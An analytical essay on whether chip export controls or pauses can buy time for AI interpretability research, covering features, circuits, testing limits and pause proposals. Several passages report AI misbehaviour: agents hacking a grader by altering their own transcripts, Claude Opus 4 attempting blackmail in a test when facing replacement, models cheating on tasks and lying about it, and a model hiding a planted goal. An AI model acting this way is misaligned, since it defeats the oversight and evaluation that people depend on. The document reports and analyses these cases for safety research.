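# Buying time for AI interpretability by slowing rivals rather than slowing oneself

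## Why AI models are hard to understand, and what slowing AI could mean

AI interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, not only its outputs. The field exists because the companies that build the most capable AI models do not know in detail how those models work. The models have also been improving faster than the research, which raises the policy question of how to get more time to understand them before they become very powerful. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued that the United States should hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips. Others argue that nobody, including American companies, should build more powerful models until researchers understand the existing ones.

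### How a model comes about

Ordinary software does what somebody wrote it to do. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app that offers to add a tip because a programmer put the offer there.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no such lines to look up. Its developers choose an architecture and a large body of text, then run a training algorithm. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each time the algorithm measures the error and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce it slightly. The developers don't choose the final values of those numbers, and they can print out every one and still not know why the finished model produces one word rather than another. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that developers grow these systems more than they build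 them. Amodei extends the comparison to a plant on a trellis, where the gardener controls the species, the water and the light but doesn't decide the plant's exact shape.

Neurons, the simple units that each output a number as the model processes text, are the obvious place to start. This approach worked fairly well with early image models, where researchers found one neuron that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. But in language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

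What researchers want instead are features, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept a person can recognise. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that takes the activity at one point in the model (call it x, a long list of numbers) and rewrites it as a sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, each f is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant offset. Patterns typically far outnumber neurons. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total of all the f's. Reducing the total drives nearly every f to zero, so a handful of patterns has to account for the activity at each moment, and people can often name the patterns found this way. To name one, researchers read the passages of text that activate it. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another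 for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million of these patterns, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

### From Dallas to Austin

A catalogue of features shows which concepts are active but not how one leads to another, so researchers also trace circuits, which are groups of features and the influences between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the idea with a small example. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". The model could have produced the same output by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or by recalling the whole answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

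To tell the two apart, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While a sparse autoencoder redescribes the activity at one point, the transcoder learns to stand in for the neurons, using 30 million features, so that researchers can follow which features raise or lower others on the way to an answer. Here, "Dallas" features raised "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" raised a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital, and that group and "Texas" together raised "say Austin". The model did take both steps, though it also used a shortcut in parallel.

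All of this describes a stand-in for Claude, so the researchers also tested the original model by changing its features directly. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model answered with capitals of other states. They then ran the same analysis on a sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and put its "California" features into the Dallas sentence while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced.

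A probe is a cruder tool that takes less work. To find out whether a model is representing Texas, a researcher collects a few thousand sentences about cities, half of them in Texas, records the model's internal activity on each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the classifier works on new sentences, the activity contains the information. But she has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it, and a successful probe, unlike the California transplant, does not establish that the model uses the information.

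These methods do not let researchers read a model's reasoning at will. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, part of the computation cannot be interpreted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, reports that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

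### Why testing behaviour does not settle the question of deception

Developers test their models, and for most purposes that is enough, but testing is a poor way to detect deceit. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is an unreliable way to find out, though one may learn something from how they answer.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. Suppose also that an honest model always passes the test. If a deceptive model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the 10% to about 5%. If a deceptive model would always pass, the figure stays at 10% no matter how many such tests the developer runs. Tests are therefore informative about clumsy deception, but they lose their value as models become more capable and get better at telling a test from real use.

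A model's account of itself can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. Anthropic asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it had done so. Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Inside, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. In another case Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and they found no trace of the calculation. Closer to the worry about deception, they studied a version of Claude that colleagues had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, and features inside it gave the goal away. (That was a planted flaw in an experiment. How far such results carry over is a matter for the section on detection.)

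Test scores can also be unreliable, because AI models may try to tamper with the grading. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skill, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents also tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to his proposals, they did this by modifying the transcripts of their own activity. A score from such a test is of very little use until someone has checked it.

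Evidence from inside a model is valuable because developers have not trained the model to make that evidence look good. Amodei warns that if they start training models to look good under interpretability tools, the tools will stop being an independent check, much as an exam stops measuring what pupils know once they have practised on the same questions.

Opacity also makes it harder for people worried about AI to prove their case. In 2025 Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he attributed this partly to the inability to look inside models and catch it. Without such evidence, people who find the danger obvious and people who find it laughable can both keep their views.

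### Compute, and why governments reach for chips

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. With more compute, a company can train a larger model on more data, test more research ideas, and run more copies of that model. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

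Advanced chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Ideas spread through published papers and in engineers' heads, and text is easy to copy, but chips are physical objects made in very few factories, with machines from very few suppliers. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic is not a neutral witness, because it competes with Chinese developers, but the case that governments can control chips does not depend on its testimony.

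Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods to named countries. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the policy, describes the aim as slowing China's progress. By 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to ship the chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country.

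That left a Chinese company free to rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described rented chips in Southeast Asia as one of the harder loopholes to close, while the Trump administration was itself open to selling China a somewhat older Nvidia chip, the H200. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required exporters to get a licence for chips if they know that the data centre receiving them will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than the many thousands in a frontier training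 run. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

Officials will review licence applications case by case, though, so the requirement isn't a ban. Chip controls also don't stop a follower from catching up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

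### Four things "slowing AI" can mean

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* predicts that governments will soon have to either deploy very powerful systems that nobody understands or slow deployment and fall behind. The second option assumes a particular party slows down, but there are at least four possibilities for who does.

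A government can slow a rival country, which is the purpose of chip controls. A company can slow itself by holding back a training run or a release, whatever its competitors do. All the companies in allied countries can slow together, by agreement or because the law requires it. Finally, all AI developers worldwide can halt.

The date that matters for safety is when anyone first builds a dangerous model. In an invented example, if nothing slowed them down, American company A would build one in January 2028, its American competitor B in April 2028, and the best Chinese developer in January 2029. The table shows when the first dangerous model would be built, and by whom, if different parties are delayed by six or eighteen months.

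| Who slows down | By six months | By eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| China only | January 2028, company A | January 2028, company A |
| Company A only | April 2028, company B | April 2028, company B |
| Companies A and B | July 2028, company A | January 2029, China |
| Everyone | July 2028, company A | July 2029, company A |

Slowing China lengthens the American lead, which is valuable to anyone who fears the Chinese government having powerful AI, but it does not change when the first dangerous model arrives. If China were ahead, slowing it would delay that model. A company that slows down alone gains three months at most, and mainly lets its competitor take the lead.

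Slowing all the allied companies can delay the first dangerous model by no more than their twelve-month lead over rivals. Slowing them further only lets a rival build it first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts this constraint on what he now calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. He wants regulation to cover every American frontier company because some will not cooperate voluntarily, and he admits that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The American Conservative calls the arrangement a cartel, and President Trump opposes any slowdown.

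Only the option in the last row has no such ceiling, but it needs the consent of the country that the first row targets and a way to check that everybody has stopped. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei's September 2026 plan asked for coordination with authoritarian governments and for continued chip controls against China, and that Beijing called it a Cold War script. Holding a rival back may well make it harder to get that rival to agree to a slowdown later.

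The table treats the dates as independent, but they are linked because a follower that relies on distillation has less to copy when the leaders slow down. The leaders may therefore lose less ground than the third row suggests.

The first and third rows can also work together. If chip controls delay China by another year, companies A and B can wait for up to twenty-four months instead of twelve before they lose first place. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead, of which the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. The American companies would get those six months only by deciding to wait. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he doubted that they would, given how much money AI is worth, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with one's toe.

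## The 2025 argument: slow China, then spend the lead on interpretability

The idea of slowing down while ahead is older than Amodei's essay. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. It forecast that AI would soon do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

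In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce successors far beyond human ability. During that process, he writes, the leading developers may have to wait six months to make sure their systems are safe, or move a large share of their compute from capabilities to safety work. A two-month lead over China would be too short for that, but a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it. He considers an international safety treaty fanciful because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that they might never recover from falling a few months behind, so each would be tempted to cheat.

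That reasoning also counts against his own proposal. If a few months can be decisive, a leader who gives up six months needs to be very sure how far behind the follower is. Aschenbrenner, who opposed an AI pause, also did not think the companies were ready to give up that time. In a companion chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, he wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety.

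Amodei started from the wish to keep democracies ahead. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his late 2024 essay, was mostly about the benefits of AI and introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He later told ChinaTalk to picture ten million people, each as capable as a Nobel laureate in every field. He called the strategy of keeping democracies ahead an "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that others privately called it "crush China" and argued that it was against America's security interests.

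In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was good enough to make many people doubt that chip controls worked. Amodei responded with another essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he argued that the controls were slowing Chinese companies and that R1 was less impressive given how much later it had come out. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less because chips were scarce, and that this might be accelerating China's progress.

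A week later, in the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei connected chip controls to safety. He said the leader can stay ahead by going faster or by holding back the adversary. Going faster leaves less time to be careful, while holding the adversary back widens the lead without using up that time, and the leader can use some of that lead to make its own systems safe. He added that this might be futile.

### The argument of *The Urgency of Interpretability*

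The April 2025 essay applies this idea to interpretability. Its argument has six premises:

1. Powerful AI will be too important and too autonomous for people to stay ignorant of how it works.
2. Interpretability is on course to become a reliable way to diagnose models, but powerful AI may well arrive first.
3. Effective, well-enforced export controls can give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China.
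4. The democracies may be able to spend part of that lead on interpretability before they go on to the most powerful systems.
5. Without the controls, the two countries will probably reach powerful AI together, and then any slowdown is essentially impossible.
6. It is too early to make companies inspect the inside of their models, but governments can make them disclose their safety practices.

Besides deception, Amodei is concerned about "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He argues that developers can find these only by chance, but might block all of them systematically if they could see inside the model. Opacity also keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain. For systems as capable as a country of geniuses, he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

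"Totally" makes that a low bar, since researchers were no longer totally ignorant even in 2025. He hopes for much more, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie or seek power to flaws that allow jailbreaks. He doesn't say how much understanding between these two levels would be enough to go ahead, and the arithmetic below depends heavily on the answer.

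In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, while companies' spending rises about tenfold. These figures allow a rough calculation of how long export controls on chips could delay a Chinese developer. Suppose the developer has one-sixteenth of an American company's compute. If export controls freeze its stock of chips, it must wait two years for costs to fall sixteenfold before it can match the American company's current model. If its compute instead grows tenfold a year, like everyone else's, the growth and the falling costs together increase its effective compute fortyfold a year, and it matches that model in about nine months.

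So the controls matter most for stopping the stock from growing. (The calculation assumes that the Chinese developer finds the same efficiencies at the same time, and it leaves out distillation and theft, which would shorten both figures.) Amodei likewise told ChinaTalk that the controls were never going to keep a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, some of them smuggled, but that a million chips cost tens of billions of dollars and are much harder to hide. He also expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up over ten to fifteen years, so the advantage is temporary. Aschenbrenner was less confident that chips were the bottleneck. He thought China could make adequate ones, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the important algorithms, so he strongly emphasized securing American labs.

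The premise about a tie rests on incentives. If two rivals are level, and each believes the technology would bring great wealth and military power, neither gains by stopping alone. People often object to American AI laws on the grounds that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this objection was "absolutely correct". A law can cover all Western companies, but nobody can impose one on both the American and Chinese governments. Amodei thought a treaty might make things 10% safer, and that the two sides should accept that improvement. He also understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and met little interest.

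Disclosure has a humbler part in the argument, because it buys no time. Amodei thought that inspecting models was too immature for a law to require, since it wasn't even clear what such a law should ask companies to do. What a government could require was that companies publish their safety and security policies and how they carry them out, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see who was behaving more responsibly. He hoped that this would produce a "race to the top". (How such laws have fared is a matter for a later section.)

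### Whether the dates fit

Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years on the current trajectory, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier, but he hoped export controls would give a buffer of only one or two years.

The shortfall is a little smaller when counted in months. Late April 2030, five years after the essay, is nearly 28 months after the last day of 2027. A leader who spent an entire two-year lead, and so reached powerful AI at the same time as China, would still be almost four months short. Amodei proposed spending only a portion of the lead, giving ChinaTalk the example of six months out of two years.

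One way to rescue the sum is to assume that powerful AI comes later. "As soon as" gives an early date, not a best guess, and at CFR Amodei said two years, three, maybe four, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in early 2029 and the MRI is ready in the spring of 2030, a slowdown of a little over a year is enough. That is a coherent scenario, though it combines the slow end of one forecast with the fast end of the other. It also wasn't the company's message to Congress in June 2025, when Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, said that powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and was then its head of policy.)

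Research could also go faster. Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, and at the April 2025 pace of research the MRI was five or ten years away. The table shows the average speedup over that pace needed for the MRI to be ready in time.

| Length of the leader's slowdown | MRI five years away | MRI ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Six months | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
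| One year | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Two years | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

A six-month slowdown helps, but faster research would still have to close most of the gap. In the ten-year case, the field has to double its pace even if the leader gives up two years. If Amodei's estimate already allowed for some acceleration, research has to speed up by more than the table shows.

Amodei first asks for interpretability research to be accelerated. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more into it, and gives competitors a reason to do so: Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He also invites academics and neuroscientists into the field, since much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of compute. Some of it can also be automated. AI systems already help label features, and Anthropic was working on ways to find circuits with less manual effort.

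Automation is also the best reason to save the slowdown until shortly before powerful AI arrives. A month of research then may be worth several months in 2025, because researchers would have much better AI assistants and could study something close to the system they are worried about. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on automation. He wants companies to have huge numbers of AI systems do safety research, starting with systems only somewhat smarter than people. But he also asks how anyone would know whether those systems were reporting their results honestly. Nobody has a good answer if the reason for slowing down is that people can't yet tell.

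The other way to close the gap is to set a less ambitious goal for interpretability. Amodei reports that Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". If the company had met that goal by the end of 2027, and powerful AI had arrived no earlier than the start of 2026, a two-year buffer would have covered the gap.

A tool can catch "most" problems and still miss most deceptive models, if the problems it misses are the ones that a model is hiding. Suppose instead that a scan catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. For the model in the previous section, a clean result would then lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 2%. That would be very useful, though 2% is still a lot for a system that may run much of an economy.

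In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner gave reasons to expect misses of this kind. A very capable model might use concepts that people don't have. Several features might also look like the one for truth, such as one for what the model knows and another for what it predicts its human raters will believe. He worried that fully reverse-engineering superhuman models would be as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain, and had more hope for a cruder "AI lie detector".

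Amodei's reply to this arithmetic is that interpretability isn't all-or-nothing. Every advance makes developers slightly better at finding problems, so an extra year of research would be worth having even if it ended well short of an MRI. He points out that a year before the essay nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. He adds in a footnote that interpretability is not the only way to reduce risk, and a slowdown would give other methods more time too.

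I think this reply works, but it supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. He writes that a lead of one or two years could determine whether there is an MRI that "essentially works" when AI becomes transformative. That is true only if the MRI would otherwise be no more than a year or two late, and by his own dates it would usually be later than that.

How developers use the extra months also matters. Amodei imagines them working somewhat like a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. But he warns against training models to look good under the tools, and adds that if developers change a model in response to its scans too many times, information about the scans gradually leaks into the training, even if they never train on the scans directly. A company that spent a six-month slowdown repeatedly scanning and changing its model might therefore have less reason to trust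 the scans at the end, even if they looked better.

### The slowdown inside the plan

Slowing China gives American researchers extra time only if American companies later slow down too, as the hypothetical dates in the previous section showed. In 2025, Amodei proposed that the leader slow down once powerful AI is close, but only if it has a clear lead by then.

Amodei didn't say in the essay who would decide to slow down, what would trigger the decision, or how anyone would know that interpretability was solid enough to go on. None of his three recommendations (more research, disclosure rules and chip controls) would require an American company to slow down. He did have a mechanism in mind, since he told both ChinaTalk and CFR that a law could restrain companies in democratic countries. But the only law on AI companies that he asked for in April 2025 was about disclosure, and he didn't call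 for the companies themselves to slow down until September 2026.

In Washington the plan got shorter still. When Clark testified to a House committee on competition with China two months after the essay, he said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because America also had to get safety right. He asked for stronger export controls, for government testing of models and for faster adoption of AI across federal agencies. He did not mention slowing down later. (He also put DeepSeek's models about six months behind the American frontier when they came out, which would not leave much to spend.)

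The premise about a tie doesn't close this gap in the argument. A slowdown may well be impossible without a lead, but it doesn't follow that a lead will produce one. A leader with a two-year advantage could simply keep going and finish two years ahead. If, as Amodei argued at CFR, whoever establishes dominance in AI will have military and economic dominance everywhere, the leader would even have a reason to keep going, because the more valuable its lead is, the more it would give up by slowing down.

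American companies also compete with one another. At the same event, Amodei recalled that shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race, but OpenAI then started one.

Amodei comes close to conceding all this in footnote 11 of the essay, where he doubts that even companies in democracies can slow down. But he thinks a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous. In his view, no such evidence existed, and the most likely source of a "smoking gun" was interpretability itself.

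Combined with the main text, this looks circular, because interpretability needs time, the time has to come from a slowdown, the slowdown needs evidence, and the evidence has to come from interpretability. I don't think this defeats the argument, because catching one model is easier than clearing all of them. To show that a particular model deceived its users to gain power, researchers need to understand one piece of its computation well enough to convince other people, whereas to show that a model is safe, they'd need to rule out every such piece. The tools of 2027 might be able to catch a deceptive model long before any tools can show that a model is safe, and a single convincing case could give researchers the time to develop better tools.

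Waiting for proof of danger before slowing down creates a more serious problem. If a model is dangerous but the tools are too weak to show it, nobody finds conclusive evidence, nobody slows down, and interpretability research gets no extra time when it needs it most. If the tools are good enough to expose the danger, a slowdown may follow, but interpretability is already some way along by then. Amodei nonetheless put the burden of proof on those who want to stop. Asked about cooperation with China, he told ChinaTalk that the number one task of safety advocates who want a pause should be to develop evidence of danger.

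People disagree about how much evidence would be compelling. In his June 2025 testimony, Clark described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in some scenarios it tried to blackmail him. Models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world, so the test still didn't meet the footnote's standard for a smoking gun.

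### Early reactions

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI quickly noticed the slowdown buried in the essay. One early reader called it an interesting endorsement of a reframed "conditional pause". Another thought it was arguably the essay's most useful point, and read "security buffer" as a new name for an existing proposal for a short, carefully timed slowdown in which companies move their resources to safety. Both readings seem right to me, and they put Amodei closer to advocates of a pause than either side's language suggests. They still differ on when to stop, who has to stop, and what should happen if the evidence is unclear.

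Other readers attacked the premises. Some thought Amodei's claim that nobody had solid real-world evidence of deception was long out of date, since OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a reputation for cheating on tasks and lying to users about it. (In a footnote, Amodei had described such cheating as more degenerate than dangerous, and he wanted evidence of a general intent to deceive for the sake of power.) Readers also raised doubts about interpretability, including the complaint that simpler and cheaper methods did better than sparse autoencoders (see the section on experiments). One critic objected that a technique that gives companies a commercial advantage may speed up the race it is supposed to make safer.

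The angriest responses were to the opening paragraph, where Amodei calls the technology's progress inexorable and writes that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". Critics pointed out that this is a very convenient belief for the head of an AI company, and that he presents it as a lesson of experience without arguing for it. Others replied that he may believe it, as many people in the field do, and that an essay doesn't have to defend every premise. But if progress really can't be stopped, the democracies can't spend their lead on interpretability either. And if they can slow down for six months late in AI development, Amodei should explain why they couldn't do so earlier.

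## The opposing argument: stop frontier development everywhere until models are understood

Advocates of a pause agree with Amodei that nobody understands in detail how frontier models work, and that very powerful systems may arrive before anybody does. But they conclude that no developer, American or Chinese, should build a stronger model until it can explain its current one.

### What the proposals would stop

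The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Max Tegmark. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and to make existing systems more interpretable. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said the pause would not affect other AI research or existing products. It admitted that the regulators and auditing systems it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, but hoped a pause would help create the political will for them.

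PauseAI, a campaign group that started in the same year, wants a pause with no set time limit. It calls for an international treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", humans will go extinct. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

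On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text than its 2023 letter (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, as saying that the statement is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

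Russell's denial seems to conflict with the word "prohibition", but the statement would stop less than that word suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to rule out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, companies could keep training ordinary models as long as they were sure that none of them would be superintelligent.

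MIRI researchers think nobody can be sure of that, so they would stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty published that November, would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a computer does. It limits computation because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and below that they would need no permission. DeepSeek's R1 had already taken roughly four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them heavily.

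The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has years of demonstrated success. They would also want scientific agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

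| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | The end of a period of at least six months |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | All countries, by treaty | Knowing how to build them safely, under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
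| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that makes AI more capable | All countries, led by the United States and China | Proven alignment methods, plus controls on misuse |

None of these proposals would let interpretability alone end the pause. Better tools might help scientists reach a consensus, but other evidence could too, and the public would still have to agree.

### Who has to prove what

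The 2023 letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Amodei put the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, telling ChinaTalk that they should find evidence of danger. If researchers couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, development would continue under Amodei's standard but stop under the letter's.

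Scher and colleagues defend the stricter rule with estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Many experts, they write, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. Amodei himself has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

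These percentages are personal judgements, and the same survey implies that most of the researchers gave a figure below 10%. But Scher and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because someone who thinks the chance is 2% could still want much more caution than AI companies show.

Opponents of a pause reply that societies don't make most inventors prove their inventions are safe, so anyone who wants to forbid one should have to show why. Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI could cure diseases. Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that doctors could cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because people couldn't recover from a failure. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of the online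 supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that early submarines often sank or exploded while engineers learned how to build them. They don't think humanity can learn to build superintelligence that way.

Developers may never be able to meet a strict burden of proof. Under the draft treaty, alignment researchers would test their methods mostly on models small enough to be legal. Success on those models would not show that the methods work on a superintelligence, which is the question in dispute. The treaty would allow exceptions for larger training runs, including some for safety evaluations, so researchers could perhaps move to larger models in small supervised steps. But before each step, someone would have to decide that it was safe, using the evidence available at the time.

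### What to do with the extra time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Amodei explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He asked, "What would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 an almost endless source of insight. If a slowdown gave developers an extra year or two before AI became critically capable, and they used it for alignment, he expected the risk of something going seriously wrong to fall greatly.

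Critics of the letter made a similar argument in 2023. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they need to build it, see how it fails and fix it. Before 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to experiment on, and spent much of their time on theory. According to these critics, that work achieved very little, and even MIRI has admitted that its efforts failed. The critics feared that a pause would send the field back to speculation.

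That worry is fair for some alignment research but less convincing for interpretability. Researchers in 2023 already had large language models and knew almost nothing about what happened inside them. The features and circuits described at the start of this report came from Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, neither of which was the largest model in its family. Interpretability tools could have improved a great deal without a stronger model to study. Amodei's point holds better for deception, because researchers can't observe a capable deceiver until one exists, though they can plant a hidden goal in a weaker model and look for it.

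Waiting for better models to study also has no natural end. Next year's models will nearly always resemble the dangerous ones more closely than this year's do, so there will nearly always be more to learn by continuing. Amodei now thinks it is time to slow down. Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early than too late, partly because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everything people do with it, which is much harder than preventing the training.

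### Why interpretability might not be enough

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that several heads of AI labs have told them an AI won't be able to deceive people who can read its mind. Their first objection is that researchers are still bad at reading AIs' minds. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that biochemists understand internal organs far better than AI researchers understand the insides of their models.

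Some specialists have also become less hopeful. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. He doesn't see how researchers could understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. An advocate of a pause could accept his view of the science and still object that governments can change the competitive pressure.

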